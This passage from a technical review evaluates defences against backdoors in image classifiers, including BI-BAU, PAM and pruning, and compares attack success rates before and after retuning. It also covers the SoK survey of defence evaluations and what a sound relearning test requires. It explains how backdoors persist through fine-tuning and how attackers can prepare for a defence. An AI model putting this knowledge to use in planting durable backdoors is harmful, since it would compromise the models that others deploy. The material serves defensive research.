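The definition covers only a network's outputs, while the retuning test measures how the network responds to further training. The underlying theory connects the two by making the strong assumption that the network is linear in its weights, with gradients that stay the same throughout training. Two networks with identical outputs on the relevant images would then respond identically to the same retuning. Gradients in real networks do change, so a network could match a clean one on every test image and still relearn the backdoor faster.

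Zhu and colleagues derive a condition for the images used in unlearning. Let $\theta_0$ be the initial weights, $\theta_c$ the weights after the clean task, and $\theta_b$ the weights after the backdoor task. For each unlearning image $x_u$, the network's gradient should satisfy

$$\nabla f(x_u)\parallel(\theta_b-\theta_c), \qquad \nabla f(x_u)\perp(\theta_c-\theta_0)$$

Suppose a network has two weights. Clean training moves them from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, and backdoor training then moves them to $(1,1)$. A good unlearning image has a gradient only in the second weight, and training on it with its correct label moves that weight from 1 back to 0. The unlearning task is therefore aligned with the backdoor in the sense that it changes the same weight, but in the opposite direction. Ordinary clean images mostly affect the first weight.

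The paper calls this condition necessary, but its proof doesn't show that. The proof requires the outputs on triggered images to return to their clean values, and then concludes that the weights must reverse their earlier changes. However, different weights could produce the same outputs. If the example had a third weight that affected neither task, its final value wouldn't matter. The condition is better understood as a sensible guideline, and it becomes hard to follow when the clean task and the backdoor share many features.

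### BI-BAU: inventing the missing examples

A defender has no triggered images, so Zhu and colleagues' method, blind inversion–backdoor adversarial unlearning (BI-BAU), creates substitutes. It alternates between two steps.

In its first step, BI-BAU searches for small changes to clean images that make the backdoored network give the wrong answer while leaving the main content recognisable. The search also favours changes that move the network's internal features in the direction associated with the backdoor. Each pixel can change by at most 25 on a scale from 0 to 255. A trigger such as a solid coloured square can alter pixels by far more than this, so BI-BAU tries to reproduce the trigger's effect on the network rather than its appearance.

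In the second step, BI-BAU trains the network to give the correct labels for the altered images. It uses elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to protect weights that matter for the clean task, and an inverted form of EWC to encourage change in those that matter for the altered images:

$$\frac{1}{1 + (\theta_b-\theta)^\top F_u(\theta_b-\theta)}$$

Here $F_u$ is the Fisher information computed on the altered images. The penalty falls as the important weights move away from $\theta_b$. BI-BAU uses this inverted form of the EWC penalty to remove a backdoor, whereas one version of SBL uses the original form to preserve one.

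An ablation with four attacks supports the second part of the design. Training on altered images alone left an average attack success rate of 66% after retuning. Adding the terms that target the backdoor reduced this to 7%, with a clean accuracy of 80.8%. Also adding the terms that protect the clean task reduced the attack success rate to 5.5% and raised clean accuracy to 84.2%.

The main experiment covered ten attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. These are the averages, with BI-BAU in the version for a defender who doesn't know the target class:

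| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | ASR after retuning | ASR after query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | not tested | not tested |
| True trigger, correct labels | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% | 30.7% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% | 45.0% |
| Shared adversarial unlearning | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% |

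BI-BAU worked nearly as well as training on the true trigger, though it lowered accuracy by six points. Against Refool, whose trigger looks like a reflection in glass, training on the true trigger reduced the attack success rate to 2.6%, but retuning brought it back to 70.8%. With BI-BAU, the rate after retuning was 11.6%. Min and colleagues' exact purification is therefore a useful benchmark, but it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is removed.

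Zhu and colleagues criticise PAM for depending on BTI-DBF, which reconstructs a trigger poorly when the backdoor shares features with the clean task. Their results fit this explanation for Refool and two other attacks of that kind, for which PAM's ASR after retuning was between 70% and 83%. The explanation doesn't account for their BadNets result, where PAM's ASR after retuning was 58%. Min and colleagues measured 1.5% with the same type of network, poisoning rate and number of poisoned images. The retuning sets may have differed, since Zhu and colleagues describe the clean part as 0.02% of the training data, which is ten images for CIFAR-10, while Min and colleagues used about a thousand. The 0.02% may be a misprint for 2%, but the comparison between the two defences remains uncertain.

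BI-BAU's settings, like PAM's, depended on the attack, with different learning rates and penalty strengths for attacks known to share features with the clean task. The method also did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where clean accuracy fell from 47.8% to 36.3% and the average ASR after retuning was 32%. The ASR of one backdoor, SIG, returned to 97%.

Zhu and colleagues also calculated the BEC, rescaled so that a clean network scores 0.12 and the backdoored one 0.88. Their figures for BadNets show that it can disagree sharply with the retuning test:

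| Defence | Rescaled BEC | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| BI-BAU | 0.15 | 3.6% |
| Shared adversarial unlearning | 0.17 | 96.9% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 0.62 | 3.6% |

Shared adversarial unlearning removed nearly as much of the backdoor as BI-BAU, as measured by the BEC, yet retuning restored the backdoor almost completely. The pruned network didn't relearn the backdoor, although its internal activity still resembled the backdoored network's. This similarity evidently doesn't determine how easily a backdoor comes back, so a low BEC can't replace a relearning test.

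### Sequential backdoor learning remains untested

The published tests of these two defences do not include SBL. Min and colleagues studied only data-poisoning attacks, which excludes attackers who control training, and SBL is not among the ten attacks that Zhu and colleagues tested.

Both defences may work better than clean fine-tuning because they train the network directly against something like the trigger. If the attacker's class outscores the correct one by 10 on a triggered image, the backdoor loss has almost no gradient, but the loss for the correct label has a gradient about 20,000 times as large. The defender still has to find images that resemble triggered ones. Flatness might also help the attacker, because if the network's scores on triggered images barely change when the weights move, the correct-label gradient will be small too, and the defender will have to move the weights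 further.

The distinction between removal and suppression also affects how to read the original SBL results. Pham and colleagues did not test whether the conventional networks could relearn their backdoors after fine-tuning, so much of those backdoors may have remained in the weights too. SBL clearly kept the backdoor working, but the experiments don't show how much more of it remained in the weights than in the conventional networks.

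Another option is to leave the backdoor in place and detect the inputs that trigger it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose repeatedly shifting the trained weights by small random amounts and recording how the loss changes on a new input and on a set of trusted images. If the new input relies on the network's ordinary workings, its loss should rise and fall with that of some trusted images. Triggered inputs show a weaker correlation. Across seven attacks and four image datasets, the method averaged 0.93 on a scale where 1 is best, compared with 0.83 for the next best defence. Such a detector makes removal less urgent for one deployment, but anyone who copies the weights and runs them without the detector still gets a working backdoor.

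### How weak evaluation hides the problem

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading conferences. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, the full ImageNet dataset. The newest of the five most commonly used attacks dates from 2021. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, although Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that this almost never happens.

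Only about 48% of papers from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences reported clean accuracy. Some of these defences only detect poisoned data or models, so the figures overstate the problem, but a reader can't judge a method that changes a network's weights without knowing its clean accuracy. In an extreme case from the review's own experiments, on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% of the data poisoned, a defence called AIBD left an average ASR of 0.0% but a clean accuracy of 3.5%.

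Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments. On ImageNet-1K, most of the defences either left the backdoor working or ruined the network's accuracy. Only Metasift combined an attack success rate (ASR) below 1% with a useful accuracy, of about 71%. It works on training data before training starts, so it can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model. The tests used each defence's default settings, which probably made some look worse than they would after tuning. When the team repeated one experiment ten times, the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single run can be misleading. Clean accuracy was stable for most.

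The review ends with eleven recommendations, including more varied datasets, repeated runs and tests on models without a backdoor. None of them includes a relearning test, so a defence could satisfy all eleven and still leave a backdoor that one poisoned image can restore.

### What a sound test needs

A test of a defence should use an attacker who knows the defence and prepares for it, as SBL's attacker does for fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues tried something similar against BI-BAU by training backdoors to share as many features as possible with the target class. The average ASR after retuning was only 7.7%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 74.8%. Such an attacker loses the backdoor but forces the defender to choose between accepting it and using a much less accurate model, so tests should report clean accuracy alongside every ASR.

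Testers should also vary the defence's learning rate, which made a large difference to the conventional backdoors in the SBL experiments. They should apply each choice of settings unchanged to every attack.

The relearning test needs the same variation. Min and colleagues retuned at one learning rate per dataset and with a fixed number of poisoned images for each attack, so a network that passed might fail with twice as many. Counting the poisoned images or training steps each network needs to reach an ASR of 50% would be more informative. If a network that was never backdoored needs 20 images and a cleaned one needs 2, the backdoor has left a strong trace. The comparison should include never-backdoored networks that have gone through the same defence, and cleaned networks retuned on an unfamiliar trigger, so that a general tendency to learn triggers quickly isn't mistaken for a trace of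 the old one.

Someone who has downloaded a suspect model can't run this test on it, because the test requires the trigger. They can instead plant their own backdoors in a similar clean model, use those to choose a defence and its settings, and then apply that defence to the suspect model.
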